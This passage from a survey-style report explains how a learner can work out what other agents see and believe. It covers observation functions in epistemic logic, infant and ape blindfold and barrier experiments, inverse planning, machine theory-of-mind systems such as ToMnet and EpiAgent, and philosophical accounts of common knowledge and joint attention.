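In words, agent i knows φ exactly when φ is true and i sees whether it is. What i sees in a state s is O_i(s), where O_i is the agent's observation function. The function must have three properties:

- An agent sees only what is really there: O_i(s) ⊆ s.
- Applying the function a second time changes nothing: O_i(O_i(s)) = O_i(s).
- Adding to a state never removes anything from view: if s ⊆ s′, then O_i(s) ⊆ O_i(s′).

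Because of the third property, if Anne works out Bob's view from only the part of the room she sees, she may miss some of what he sees, but she will not credit him with seeing anything he doesn't. To guarantee this, the function has to treat a line of sight as blocked until the state shows that it is clear. Otherwise, Anne might conclude that Bob sees something hidden from him by a screen she hasn't noticed.

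An agent remembers the last value it saw and goes on believing it until it sees evidence of a change. In Hu and colleagues' example, a box contains the number 2, and agents a and b can each see when the other is looking inside. Agent a looks and steps away. A hidden third agent then subtracts one, and agent b looks and sees 1. Agent a still believes that the number is 2 and, having seen b look, wrongly believes that b thinks so too. Agent b believes that the number is 1 and, having no reason to suspect a change, wrongly believes that a thinks so too. A learner can calculate all these beliefs from a record of what was in the box and who could see it at each moment.

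The mirror case can also be handled if the state includes Bob's location. Anne last saw Bob walk out to the corridor, which has no view of the coin, so she believes that he is still there and does not see it. In fact, he has moved to the mirror and sees the coin.

| Language | What the learner has to find | Can it express the mirror? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted event models | The events and every arrow, afresh for each occasion | Yes |
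| Edge-conditioned event models | A few events, and the condition on each arrow | Yes |
| Original mA∗ | When each agent observes or is aware of the action | No |
| mA∗ checked world by world | The same conditions, and what agents believe about the facts in them | Yes |
| Seeing-based rules with memory | What each agent can see in each state | Yes, if the state includes where Bob is |

Rules based on seeing seem to give a learner the most for the least information, because they often need only a little geometry. One setting that Hu and colleagues modelled, Big Brother logic, concerns what surveillance cameras can see. A camera's position, direction and angle of view determine what it sees in every state, so the learner doesn't need a table that lists this state by state.

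They exclude some things that a learner may need, though. Hu and colleagues have two ways to evaluate statements, and the faster one misses some obvious conclusions. With the faster one, an agent that cannot see the coin does not know that it is either heads or not heads. The memory rule also assumes that whatever nobody is watching stays as it was. Under this rule, someone who puts a kettle on the stove and leaves the room would still believe the water is cold. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2024) proposes a predictive version of the model to deal with change.

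### The next guest in the summer house

Even with a good language, the learner must still find out what each of the others can see. It can avoid most of this work by assuming that they see what it would see in their place. It already has an observation function for itself, and it can reuse it:

Obs_Bob(s) = Obs_learner(s′)

where s′ is the state s with the learner standing where Bob stands. If the assumption is correct, just one of the 3^48 tables is left.

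Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with a summer house that Agnes has borrowed from a friend and never visited. In one room she finds a switch that seems to do nothing. The door to the next room is closed. She discovers, by opening it or looking through the keyhole, that the switch controls the light in there. At the end of her stay another friend, Bertram, arrives for his first visit. The door is closed again, and the light behind it is on.

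By now Agnes knows all about the switch and the light. To help Bertram, she has to set that knowledge aside and ask what she could see from this room on her first day, which was just the switch and a closed door. So she tells him that the light next door is on, that this switch controls it, and that he should turn it off before he leaves. If she had assumed that he knew everything she knows, she would have had no reason to mention it.

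This is why Bolander and colleagues wanted a learner of explicit knowledge, even though implicit knowledge includes more. Bertram will share Agnes's view from this room, but not her memories. However, that view gives only a minimum of what he knows. Once Bertram has opened the door himself, he knows more than he can see from the room with the switch, and Agnes would underestimate his knowledge if she considered only his present view.

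### Blindfolds and barriers

Psychologists have tested whether infants and other animals take this shortcut. They give the subjects a private experience of a new object, such as a blindfold, and then see whether the subjects use that experience to predict what somebody else will do. Cecilia Heyes proposed a design of this kind, later known as the goggles test, to distinguish reading minds from reading behaviour.

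Babies of 14 and 18 months do not follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult, but they do if the adult wears the blindfold around the forehead instead. Babies of 12 months don't make this distinction. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes an experiment by Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) that tested whether experience would teach them to. One group of 12-month-olds tried an opaque blindfold, a second tried a blindfold with a window in it, and a third had no blindfold. All of them then saw a blindfolded adult turn toward an object. Most of the babies who had tried the opaque blindfold did not turn to look at the object, while the other two groups did.

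*Do 18-month-olds really attribute mental states to others?* (Senju, Southgate and colleagues, 2011) extended the question from what others see to what they believe. Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and the others wore a trick blindfold that looked identical but was transparent from the inside. Both groups then watched an actor see an object go into a box. The actor put on the same kind of blindfold the infant had worn, and a puppet took the object away. When the actor's blindfold came off, infants who had worn the opaque one looked at the box where the object had been, as if they expected the actor to search there, but those who had worn the trick one did not.

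In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues reported a similar test with 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans) in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They replaced the blindfold with a wheeled barrier covered in white cloth. For 23 of the apes, the cloth was opaque. For the other 24, it was a mesh that looked just as solid from a distance but was see-through up close. For about five minutes, an experimenter held objects and food next to the barrier and then behind it.

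The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same film. A character in an ape costume hides an object in one of two boxes while a man looks on. The man goes behind the barrier, with his legs still showing underneath. The costumed character moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches toward a point between the two boxes for six seconds. During the reach, an eye tracker recorded where each watching ape looked.

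Kano and colleagues had two measures. The first was which box the ape looked at first, and here the groups did not differ (p = 0.46). The second was a score that compared looking times:

(time on original box − time on other box) / (time on both)

On this score, apes that had found the barrier opaque favoured the original box more than apes that had found it see-through (p = 0.033). The opaque group also favoured it more than expected by chance (p = 0.019), whereas the see-through group did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.42). These comparisons include 13 apes from the opaque group and 17 from the see-through group.

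This evidence is modest, since it comes from 30 animals and one of two measures. The researchers had reason to trust that measure more, because earlier studies had found it more consistent. They also used the version of the film in which the man misses both the move and the removal, and results from that version had been harder to replicate with people.

Other results with animals are mixed. Chimpanzees that had tried on see-through and opaque masks did not prefer to beg from a person wearing the see-through one. When competing for food, however, chimpanzees did use their experience of a screen to choose where to steal. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed a barrier test. Kano and colleagues interpret the food result as a sign that chimpanzees may have the ability but use it only when enough is at stake. It would be wise to expect less of apes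 than of 18-month-old children until somebody repeats the barrier experiment.

### Did they learn about seeing, or about behaviour?

The main rival explanation is that infants and apes rely on rules about behaviour. People tend to look for things where they last saw them, and an animal could learn or inherit that rule without understanding what a belief is. This could explain many earlier results, because the subjects could see the actor's eyes or see the actor leave the room.

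The blindfold and barrier tests remove those cues. Every ape saw the same man do the same things, so his behaviour could not have made the two groups respond differently. None had seen anyone else use such a barrier. The infants in the blindfold study also had no chance to learn how blindfolded people behave because, as Senju and colleagues point out, they could not observe themselves or others wearing the blindfolds.

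Heyes was still not persuaded by the study of infants. She argued that the two groups might have watched the film differently, because infants who had worn the trick blindfold might have found the actor's blindfold less distracting and so been more likely to notice that the object had gone. They might also have recognised the cloth from home, or picked up on differences in how the experimenters behaved during the first phase. Kano and colleagues designed their study with these objections in mind. Their cloth was new to the apes, the same experimenter at each site performed the same actions for both groups, and eye tracking showed no difference in how the groups attended to the barrier or the moving object.

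An objection that is harder to answer is that an ape might learn only that this barrier is an obstacle, and then apply a rule it already had, that individuals do not react to what happens behind obstacles. The ape would not need to understand anything about seeing. The barrier experiment cannot rule this out, and it is hard to imagine a looking-time experiment that could.

Which account is right makes little difference to narrowing down who observes what. On either account, the ape took the shortcut of learning about the barrier through its own eyes and using that to predict what somebody else would respond to. The difference matters later, when the ape has to work out what one individual thinks another has seen, because a rule about obstacles is not enough for that.

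### Learning from one's own beliefs

Machines can take the shortcut as well. An agent that acts on its beliefs can record them at each step, though it can never read the beliefs of others. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, used this idea to train a simple neural network to predict what an actor would do and what it intended. In one version, the network also learned to infer the actor's beliefs from examples of the learner's own decisions.

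The network given the extra task of learning about beliefs predicted actions and intentions more accurately and needed less experience to do so. The gain was largest when the actor was acting on its beliefs, as we would expect if the network had learned something real about them. The improvement also persisted when the actors had different bodies from the learner.

Bianco and colleagues built on a 2018 model by Rabinowitz and others. Rabinowitz's group had considered training on an agent's own beliefs but doubted that it would work outside simple settings, because examples from oneself may be too biased. The new results weaken that doubt by showing that self-observation helps a network predict what others do. They do not remove it, because a network can get better at these predictions while still being wrong about what a particular actor can see, as long as the mistake seldom affects the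 actor's next move.

### Where the shortcut fails

An agent's own experience with an object is a guide to what someone else can see only if the other person's object is of the same kind, and the agent may not be able to tell that by looking. In the barrier experiment, all the apes saw the same film with the same barrier, so if one group took the man to be able to see through it and the other did not, one group was wrong. An infant that has worn an opaque blindfold makes the same mistake when it meets someone wearing a trick blindfold that can be seen through.

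Distance also affects what an agent can see. An ape that had seen the mesh only from across the room would have taken it for a solid screen and misjudged what someone standing close to the mesh could see. The learner must work out what it would see from the other agent's position, which can be very different from what it sees now. In *Neural signatures for sustaining object representations attributed to others*, eight-month-old infants watch a film of an object in a box with two sides missing. As the box turns, the object may be visible to the infant, to the actor in the film, to both or to neither. A learner that assumed the actor shared its view would be wrong in two of these four cases.

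Agnes could tell what Bertram could observe because she had stood in the same room. The learner needs a geometric model to work out what is visible from a place where it has never been. It also needs to know where the other agent is. Anne could know exactly what people can see in the mirror and still be wrong about what Bob sees, because she thinks he is in the corridor.

The assumption fails when agents have different senses, even if they stand in the same spot. In a dark room, a robot whose depth camera works without light would wrongly conclude that the person beside it can see the chair in their path. A person who cannot smell the food in a closed bag may be surprised when a dog finds it. Projection can therefore lead an agent to overestimate or underestimate what others observe.

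Attention is the hardest to deal with. In Baral and colleagues' story of the locked box, A distracts C before opening it. C is still in the room and able to see, but is no longer looking at the box. The learner can allow for this by adding "C is looking at the box" to its list of facts, if it can tell where C is looking. Someone may also stare at the box while thinking of something else. The learner's own experience is a poor guide to such lapses, because it learned from observations it was paying attention to.

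Projection can be useful even when it is not exactly right. If it gives the wrong label in at most two of the 48 cells, 4,609 tables remain: the projected one, 96 that differ from it in one cell, and 4,512 that differ in two. A learner might be able to choose among these by watching what the other agents do. But such mistakes usually affect several cells together. If Bob is colour-blind, projection may be wrong about him in every state where the colour of something matters. A learner that records the cause, "Bob can't tell red from green", corrects all those cells at once and can better predict what Bob will do in rooms that neither of them has entered yet.

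## Inferring observations and beliefs from what others do and say

Once a learner has narrowed down who might see what, it can test the remaining possibilities by watching how the others behave. Suppose Anne moves a ball from the left cupboard to the right one while Bob sits nearby with a newspaper. Later Bob goes to the left cupboard. This suggests that he missed the move and is looking for the ball, but he may have seen the move and want the biscuits, which are also in the left cupboard.

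Bob's actions depend on his observations, beliefs and desires, but the learner sees only his actions. Several combinations of the three can lead to the same action.

### Did Bob miss the move, or does he want the biscuits?

Suppose the learner initially thinks Bob is equally likely to have seen or missed the move. Bob wants either the ball or the biscuits, and he knows where the biscuits are. He goes where he thinks his target is with probability 0.95, and otherwise goes somewhere else by mistake. The last column of the table shows what changes if the biscuits are in a third cupboard.

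| Did he see the move? | What he wants | Chance he goes left | Chance he goes left if the biscuits are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ball | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Yes | Ball | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| No | Biscuits | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| Yes | Biscuits | 0.95 | 0.025 |

Let q be the prior probability that Bob wants the ball. If he missed the move, he goes left with probability 0.95 whatever he wants. If he saw it, he goes left with probability 0.05q + 0.95(1 − q), which is 0.95 − 0.9q. Bayes' rule then gives

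P(missed it | went left) = 0.95 / (1.9 − 0.9q)

If the learner is 90% sure that Bob wants the ball, the probability that he missed the move is 0.87. If the learner thinks Bob is equally likely to want the ball or the biscuits, the probability is 0.66. If the learner is certain that Bob wants the biscuits, it stays at 0.5, because he would have gone left whether or not he saw the move.

Watching the same scene again hardly helps. Say that Anne keeps putting the ball back and moving it again, with Bob in the same chair and wanting the same thing, and that he goes left every time. This soon rules out that he sees the moves and wants the ball. The other three possibilities all predict that he goes left with probability 0.95, so their relative chances never change. The probability that he misses the moves rises to 0.91 if q is 0.9, or to 0.67 if q is 0.5, and no number of repetitions will take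 it any higher. (Repetition would help if Bob wanted the ball on some days and the biscuits on others. If he could see the moves, he would then sometimes go right.)

Moving the biscuits to a third cupboard while Bob is clearly watching does help. He then has a good reason to go left only if he wants the ball and didn't see it being moved. If he goes left, the probability that he missed the ball's move is 0.95 when q is 0.5 and 0.97 when q is 0.9.

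If he goes to the third cupboard instead, the learner finds out that he wants the biscuits, but the probability that he saw the ball move returns to 0.5. An action is evidence about an observation only if the agent would have acted differently without that observation, and he would go after the biscuits in the same way wherever the ball was. To find out what he can see from his chair, the learner has to move the biscuits when he may not be looking.

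### Running a planner backwards

A planner works out what to do from beliefs and desires. Inverse planning starts from the observed actions instead, considers many combinations of beliefs and desires, and favours those that would have made the actions sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as a model of how people understand each other's actions. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) used it to infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to include what the agent perceives and compared it with human judgments.

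For a single action, their formula is

Pr(B, D, O, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | O, B₀) × Pr(O | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, S the situation, O what the agent sees, and D what it wants. B₀ is what the agent believes before seeing O, and B₁ is what it believes afterward. From right to left, the factors are the probabilities of the starting conditions, what the agent then sees, what it comes to believe, and what it does as a result. In the cupboard example, the 0.5 for seeing the move is a value of Pr(O | S), and the 0.95 is a value of Pr(A | B₁, D).

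The model also gives every step a small penalty, so a detour suggests that the agent expects to find something worth the extra steps. Agents usually choose the best action but sometimes choose a worse one.

In the first experiment, participants watched a student look for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one scene, he leaves his office and sees a Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears.

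A single walk can reveal this much because the student's beliefs change halfway through while his desires stay the same. Walking past the Korean truck shows that he hopes for something better, and turning back shows that the Lebanese truck is not what he hoped for. The learner would also find out more about Bob by watching for longer. If Bob wants the biscuits, he takes them and sits down, but if he wants the ball, he finds that it is gone and starts to search.

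In the second experiment, participants could not see which cart was in each of three spots and had to work it out from someone else's search. They knew that he liked the Afghani cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, and that either of the first two might be closed. In one scene, he sees the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, and then returns to the north. He would have stopped at an open Afghani cart, and he would have gone on to the east if a better cart could still be there. So the Burmese cart must be in the north, the Afghani cart in the west but closed, and the Colombian cart in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement.

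Baker and colleagues compared the predictions of four models with participants' average ratings in 73 scenes from the first experiment and 19 from the second. The table gives the correlations.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
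| Uses only cues from movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row shows a learner that ignores the limits of what others see. It fails to predict the belief ratings, and it also does worse on desires because it has to explain every mistaken detour as a preference. The movement-cue model predicts beliefs almost as well as the full model, but it needed ten weights fitted to the participants' own ratings, and another 48 for the second experiment.

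The model matches human judgment about as well as one could hope, but these results do not show that the method can discover what others can see. Baker and colleagues assumed that an agent notices everything in its line of sight. They also told participants in the second experiment what the agent wanted, which removed most of the confound. A learner could treat the observation function as one more unknown, but it would then have another way to explain every action, so it would need many scenes in which the other agent's goal is obvious.

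The method also depends on agents having sensible reasons for what they do, but Bob may go to the left cupboard out of habit. Baker and colleagues left out five of their original 78 scenes because no rational agent would have acted as the agent in those scenes did.

### A network that learned to watch

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-written planner with a neural network called ToMnet. Simulated agents moved around small grids with walls and coloured objects, and they differed in their rewards and in how much of the grid they could see. ToMnet's input included the whole grid and every move, but not the agents' rewards or the limits of their sight.

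The network had three parts. One summarised how an agent had behaved in earlier episodes, another summarised the current episode so far, and the third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. After training on many agents, ToMnet could predict the behaviour of new ones from a few examples. It passed a version of the test in which Sally looks for an object where she left it, and could infer what different agents could see from their behaviour alone.

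ToMnet could do this despite the confound because the new agents came from the same population as its training agents. It had learned which combinations of desires and eyesight were common, and this knowledge served the same purpose as the priors in the cupboard example. Rabinowitz and colleagues showed the effect most clearly with agents that moved at random. A network trained on agents that almost always repeat one move learned to draw a strong conclusion from a single move. A network trained on more erratic agents learned to draw a weaker one, so each would predict the other's agents poorly.

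ToMnet is now mainly of historical interest. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes a system in which an observer with a camera predicted a robot's path, even when the robot's view differed from the observer's. Other researchers trained agents to guess hidden information and act on the guess. *EpiAgent* (2026) reviews some of this work, including a 2020 method called Policy Belief Learning, which needed the true hidden information during training. Learners seldom get that information outside a simulation, because usually nobody records what other agents saw. *EpiAgent* also describes Hypothetical Minds, a 2024 system that prompts a language model to keep a list of hypotheses about other agents' strategies but does not train it to make better ones.

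### Scoring a guess by what happens next

EpiAgent is also the name of a training method that does without such a record. The agent is a language model that plays a game against a copy of itself. At each turn, it does four things:

1. It reads the history of the game and writes down a guess about the opponent's hidden characteristics.
2. It chooses an action in light of the guess.
3. It sees how the opponent responds.
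4. It scores the guess by how probable that response would have been if the guess were right.

The score is

r = log p(response | history, own action, guess)

The language model itself supplies the probability. Training switches back and forth between making better guesses and choosing better actions.

The researchers tested this on two games. In one, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and each has secret instructions to be patient, balanced or urgent. The other is a five-round version of Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, and each player has one of four betting styles. During training, the agent got better at identifying its opponent's style without ever being told the right answer.

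The researchers tested whether the guesses were useful by replacing them with random ones and then with the truth. In one of the two poker roles, the average reward was 0.05 with random guesses, 0.18 with the agent's own guesses and 0.23 with the truth. The agent's own guesses therefore gave it 72% of the benefit of knowing the truth. The figure was 78% in the other poker role and 80% for the buyer, but only 23% for the seller.

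This works because the opponent responds much as the agent's own model would in its place. During training, the same model plays both sides. The test opponents used other methods, but they all ran on the same underlying language model. The agent is using the shortcut of projecting from itself, but to predict how others choose rather than what they see. This shortcut may work less well with people, or with agents built on another model.

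The score does not remove the confound either. When Bob goes left, the guesses "he missed the move and wants the ball" and "he saw the move and wants the biscuits" both score log 0.95, or about −0.05. The guess "he saw the move and wants the ball" scores much lower, at log 0.05, or about −3. Training with this score can separate the first two guesses only if the situations vary enough for them to lead to different predictions.

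EpiAgent guesses how an opponent likes to play and, in the bargaining game, the opponent's price limits. The same score could in principle train guesses about what an opponent has observed, but the experiments did not test this. They also did not cover beliefs about beliefs.

### Answering questions without a model

*Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (Mocanu, Belle and Juba, 2023) presents a learner that answers one question at a time, such as "does Anne know that Bob doesn't know?", directly from its background knowledge and a set of partial observations. It does this without trying to describe how the other agents observe and think.

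For each observation, the learner checks whether the statement follows logically from that observation and the background knowledge. It accepts the statement if the check fails for no more than a chosen fraction ε of the observations. The statement then counts as usually true, which is a weaker standard than logical proof. Mocanu and colleagues call this implicit learning, because the learner benefits from regularities in its observations without writing them down.

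A card game illustrates the method. Anne and Bob each get one card from a set numbered 1 to 4, and the higher card wins. Anne has looked at her card, but Bob has not yet looked at his. The learner tests the statement that Anne knows she has won and knows that Bob doesn't know she has. Over four games, Anne draws 4, 3, 4 and 4. The statement follows whenever she has the 4, but not when she has the 3, since Bob might then have the 4. It therefore passes in three games out of four, so the learner accepts it if ε is 0.25, without needing any data about Bob's state of mind.

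The number of observations needed is

m = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

where γ is the margin of error and δ is the chance of a wrong answer. With a margin of 0.05 and a 1% chance of error, the learner needs about 920 observations, whether the setting has ten basic facts or ten thousand. By comparison, the exact learners described earlier may need data that grow exponentially with the number of facts.

The logical checks take the most computation, because reasoning about what several agents know is very hard in general. Mocanu and colleagues reduce the checks to ordinary logic without knowledge operators, but even these reduced checks are fast only for restricted kinds of statement. Mocanu (2021), in *On the Learnability of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Logics*, had already found a fast method for background knowledge and observations that consist of simple statements joined by "and".

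These inferences depend mostly on background knowledge, which has to be correct in every case. It includes what Anne believes Bob knows at the start, and a sensing function that specifies what each agent learns from each action. For example, when Bob looks at a card, he learns the number and everyone else learns only that he has looked. The newcomer in this report doesn't have that function and is trying to find it.

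The method cannot start without background knowledge. If that knowledge does not cover what Bob can see from his chair, then "Bob knows that the ball is on the right" will not follow from any observation of the cupboards, and the learner will always reject the statement, even if it is true. A rejection therefore means only that the learner could not establish the statement.

### Learning who saw what from what they say

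*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) presents a way to learn who observes what. It uses the usual models of possible worlds and links, but each link is a number between 0 and 1 instead of being present or absent. A computer can then adjust the links gradually until the model agrees with a given set of statements. The statements in Sulc's examples are about what agents know or believe, so the learner does not have to work out what the agents want, which is a big advantage as long as nobody is trying to mislead it.

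In one example, four robots watch a warehouse with eight shelves and four boxes. Each robot's camera covers only some of the shelves, and the learner does not know which. For every shelf, each robot reports that it knows there is a box, knows there isn't one, or does not know.

The learner can't tell what a robot sees just from what it knows, because robots can also count. Robot 1 sees shelves 1 to 4. If all four have a box, it knows that shelf 8 is empty without seeing it. The learner also needs reports of both knowledge and ignorance. If it received only "I know" reports, it could fit them all with a model in which the robot rules out every possible world, since such a robot formally knows everything. If it received only "I don't know" reports, it could suppose that the robot sees nothing.

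There are 70 ways to place the boxes, and the learner received reports for 28 of them. In all five runs, it identified exactly which shelves each camera covered. It then correctly answered all the new questions, such as whether one robot knows that another knows what is on a certain shelf.

This succeeded because Sulc assumed that each camera covers the same shelves in every placement. The learner then had to find only nine numbers per robot, one for each shelf and one threshold. A version without the assumption had to learn 4,900 links per robot, and it learned nothing useful about the 42 placements it had no reports for. Sulc points out that, with the assumption, a much simpler rule works equally well: a robot can see the shelves it always reports on.

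The reports must also be true to count as knowledge. When Sulc simulated a camera that always showed a box on shelf 7, the robot made 39 false reports. A learner with a strict rule that everything a robot knows is true could not fit those reports, which revealed the fault. When the rule was only a preference, a learner treated the camera as if it worked.

Sulc's other example is closer to Bob and the cupboards. The learner reads short stories. In one, Anne and Bob are in the kitchen, the ball is in the box, Bob leaves, and Anne moves the ball to the basket. The training data includes the right answers to questions like "where does Bob think the ball is?", but not who saw what. A neural network reads the story from each person's point of view and estimates the probability that the person saw each event. In the model, people believe whatever they last saw. If this gives the wrong answer, training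 adjusts the estimates of who saw what.

One answer is often consistent with several possibilities for what an agent saw. Suppose the ball is put in the box, moved to the basket, and then moved back to the box, and Bob thinks it is in the box. He may have seen all three events or only the first, and five of the eight possible combinations of events fit his answer. The network can still learn what it means for Bob to leave the kitchen, because other stories contain the same wording and have more informative answers.

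It learned this from 3,000 stories. On new stories of the same kind, it correctly answered 95% of questions about what one person thinks and 79% of four-level questions, such as "where does Anne think Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the ball is?", although it had never trained on nested questions. On stories from an existing test called Hi-ToM, it scored 99% and 90%. The same network trained to answer directly, without the logic, scored 68% and 38%.

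However, the training easily went wrong. In a pilot, the network ended up treating everyone as observing nothing, and with another way of scoring the answers, all five runs ended with it treating everyone as observing everything. The stories also follow fixed templates, and Sulc notes that a hand-written tracker would be perfect if it were given information about who was in the room.

### Where the rule for nested belief breaks down

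Sulc's model answers a nested question, such as where Anne thinks Bob thinks a ball is, by finding the last event that everyone named in the question observed. If Anne saw the ball go into the box and then into the basket, but Bob saw it only in the box, the model correctly answers that Anne thinks Bob thinks it is in the box.

In the earlier story, Sally secretly watches Anne move a marble from a basket to a box. The move is the last event they both observed, so the rule implies that Anne thinks Sally believes the marble is in the box. This is wrong, because Anne thinks nobody is watching and so expects Sally to look in the basket.

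Better training could not fix this, because the events that Anne and Sally both observed are the same whichever of them comes first in the question. So the rule must give the same answer to "where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" and "where does Sally think Anne thinks the marble is?" The correct answers are the basket and the box, respectively, so the rule will get at least one wrong no matter who it assumes saw what. The high scores on Hi-ToM do not contradict this, because Sulc used only the stories without deception, in which people see what happens in the room they are in.

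We can repair the rule by letting what Sally observes depend on the world, as Buckingham and colleagues did for mA∗. We add an event in which Sally goes to her hiding place, and count her as seeing the move only in worlds where that event has happened. Sally knows that she hid, but Anne does not know this, so the two questions now get different, correct answers.

The repaired model would still be hard to learn from the kind of answers that Sulc used. Sally and Anne would both say they think the marble is in the box, whether Sally was hiding or standing openly beside Anne. The learner would therefore have to know from other stories that people can see out of hiding places, and notice that Anne did not see Sally go into one. It would be easier to ask Anne where Sally will look, because she will say the box if Sally is standing beside her and the basket if Sally is hiding.

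## Joint attention as a way to make observations common knowledge

Psychologists and philosophers say that two or more agents are in joint attention when they openly attend to the same thing together, as Anne and Bob do when they stand side by side and look at the same coin. A learner that recognises joint attention finds out at once what both agents observed and what each thinks the other observed. Sally's hiding place is harder for a learner because what Sally sees differs from what Anne thinks Sally sees.

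### Why glances never finish the job

Suppose that Anne and Bob try to establish common knowledge that the coin is heads by checking each other's eyes. Bob looks up from the coin and sees Anne looking at it, so he knows that she knows it is heads. Then he catches her glancing at him while he looks at the coin, so he knows that she knows that he knows. But she may not have noticed that he caught her. Each glance adds one level of knowledge about what the other knows, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of glances can establish it.

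People sometimes deliberately add a single level to what they know about each other's knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown, she glares at him, and he says it was his fault. Both already knew that, but he says it so that she will know he knows.

Nobody goes through this over a coin on a table, and in 1969 the philosopher David Lewis explained why nobody has to. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, set out his account as four conditions. Let S be the fact that Anne and Bob are standing over the coin in good light, in full view of each other. The conditions then amount to this:

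- If S holds, each of them has reason to believe that it does.
- Anyone with reason to believe S also has reason to believe that the other has reason to believe S.
- Anyone with reason to believe S has reason to believe that the coin shows heads.
- Each has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from S.

Anne has reason to believe S, and so has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe S too. She concludes from S that the coin shows heads. Since Bob reasons as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe it shows heads. She reached that conclusion from S as well, so Bob can reach the same conclusion about her. She therefore has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that she has reason to believe the coin shows heads, and this step can be repeated indefinitely.

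Each step in Lewis's chain is a reason to believe something, and people often have reasons to believe things they never think about. The chain can therefore be endless even though people can think only finitely many thoughts. When Bob is at the secret mirror, the argument fails at the first condition, because Anne has no reason to believe that he can see her or the coin.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer kept the chain of actual knowledge in his 1972 account but argued that most of it is tacit. He compared this to how every philosophy don in Oxford knows that his own maternal grandmother was never married to Mussolini. The dons had presumably never thought about it, but if asked, they would have said at once that she wasn't.

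In 1981, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall proposed that people establish mutual knowledge in the second or so it takes to say "the candle" by looking for one piece of evidence, which they called copresence. In physical copresence, the speaker, the listener and the candle are together in plain view. If each person also assumes that the other is paying attention and is rational, both can immediately treat the candle as mutually known. These assumptions may be wrong, so this is only a rule of thumb, but it suits a learner well because it can use a camera to check where people and objects are.

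### Is joint attention made of parts?

People can be copresent and wrongly believe they are not. Peacocke (2002), in *Joint Attention*, imagines two people facing each other through a thick pane of glass that each mistakes for a one-way mirror. Both watch an animal off to one side, and each sees the other watching it, but this is not common knowledge because each thinks the other cannot see him.

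We cannot capture the missing openness by rewriting Schiffer's chain with "perceives" in place of "knows". The Mussolini defence works for knowledge because knowledge can be tacit. Perceiving something means being in a certain conscious state now, and nobody is in the state of perceiving that she perceives that he perceives, fifty levels deep. Peacocke proposes three conditions instead:

- (a) Both people attend to the object.
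- (b) Each is aware that their attention is open to view. Whatever one of them notices about the other's attention, the surroundings contain enough information for the other to notice that noticing, and so on.
- (c) Each is aware that this whole state of awareness, (a) to (c), exists.

The people at the glass do not meet condition (b). Condition (c) refers to itself, much as the fixed-point definition of common knowledge does. Peacocke defends this by imagining an encyclopedia with an entry stating that Rome is Italy's capital and that the encyclopedia contains this very entry. It follows that the encyclopedia is committed to the entry, committed to being committed to it, and so on to any depth. If the entry had stated only that the encyclopedia contains the fact about Rome, the derivation would soon have stopped. People in joint attention can similarly derive further levels of awareness,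 but because their minds are finite, they derive only as many as they need.

The philosopher John Campbell holds that joint attention is basic, meaning that it cannot be built up from states that each person could be in alone. On his view, when two people attend to an object together, each is part of the other's experience of the object, as someone attending to it with them. *Joint Attention and Common Knowledge* (2018), a thesis that assesses this approach, describes it as treating mutual awareness as primitive.

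Peacocke objects to accounts of this kind. If "attending with me" means only attending to the same thing, the two people at the glass count as jointly attending. If it means attending jointly, the account is circular. A defender of the basic view can accept the second point, because they think joint attention has no parts and so don't try to analyze it.

The main attraction of the basic view is that babies seem to attend jointly, and condition (b) is demanding for a baby. Peacocke replies that people can experience a feature they couldn't describe. For example, we see a shape as a diamond because we see it as symmetrical about the lines that bisect its angles, though few of us could say so. That makes (b) less implausible for a one-year-old, but it is hard to know how to test it. Even if Campbell is right about the experience, Peacocke's account is more useful to a learner than Campbell's,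 because it gives the learner something to check when telling a window from a supposed mirror.

### What children do

In 1975, Michael Scaife and Jerome Bruner had an adult catch a baby's eye and then look to one side. Only a minority of the youngest babies, aged two to four months, looked the same way, but all of those aged 11 to 14 months did so at least once. Joint attention requires more than following a gaze, since a baby can follow one without any idea that the adult has noticed the baby looking.

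By 14 months, babies also keep track of what an adult has already seen. Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) describe an experiment in which an adult saw three objects, one of them new to her, and got excited. To work out which one she meant, a baby had to know that people get excited about new things and know which object was new to her. In another experiment, an adult reacted excitedly towards a single object. Babies took her to mean that object if it was new to her, but otherwise looked around the room, as if for something else.

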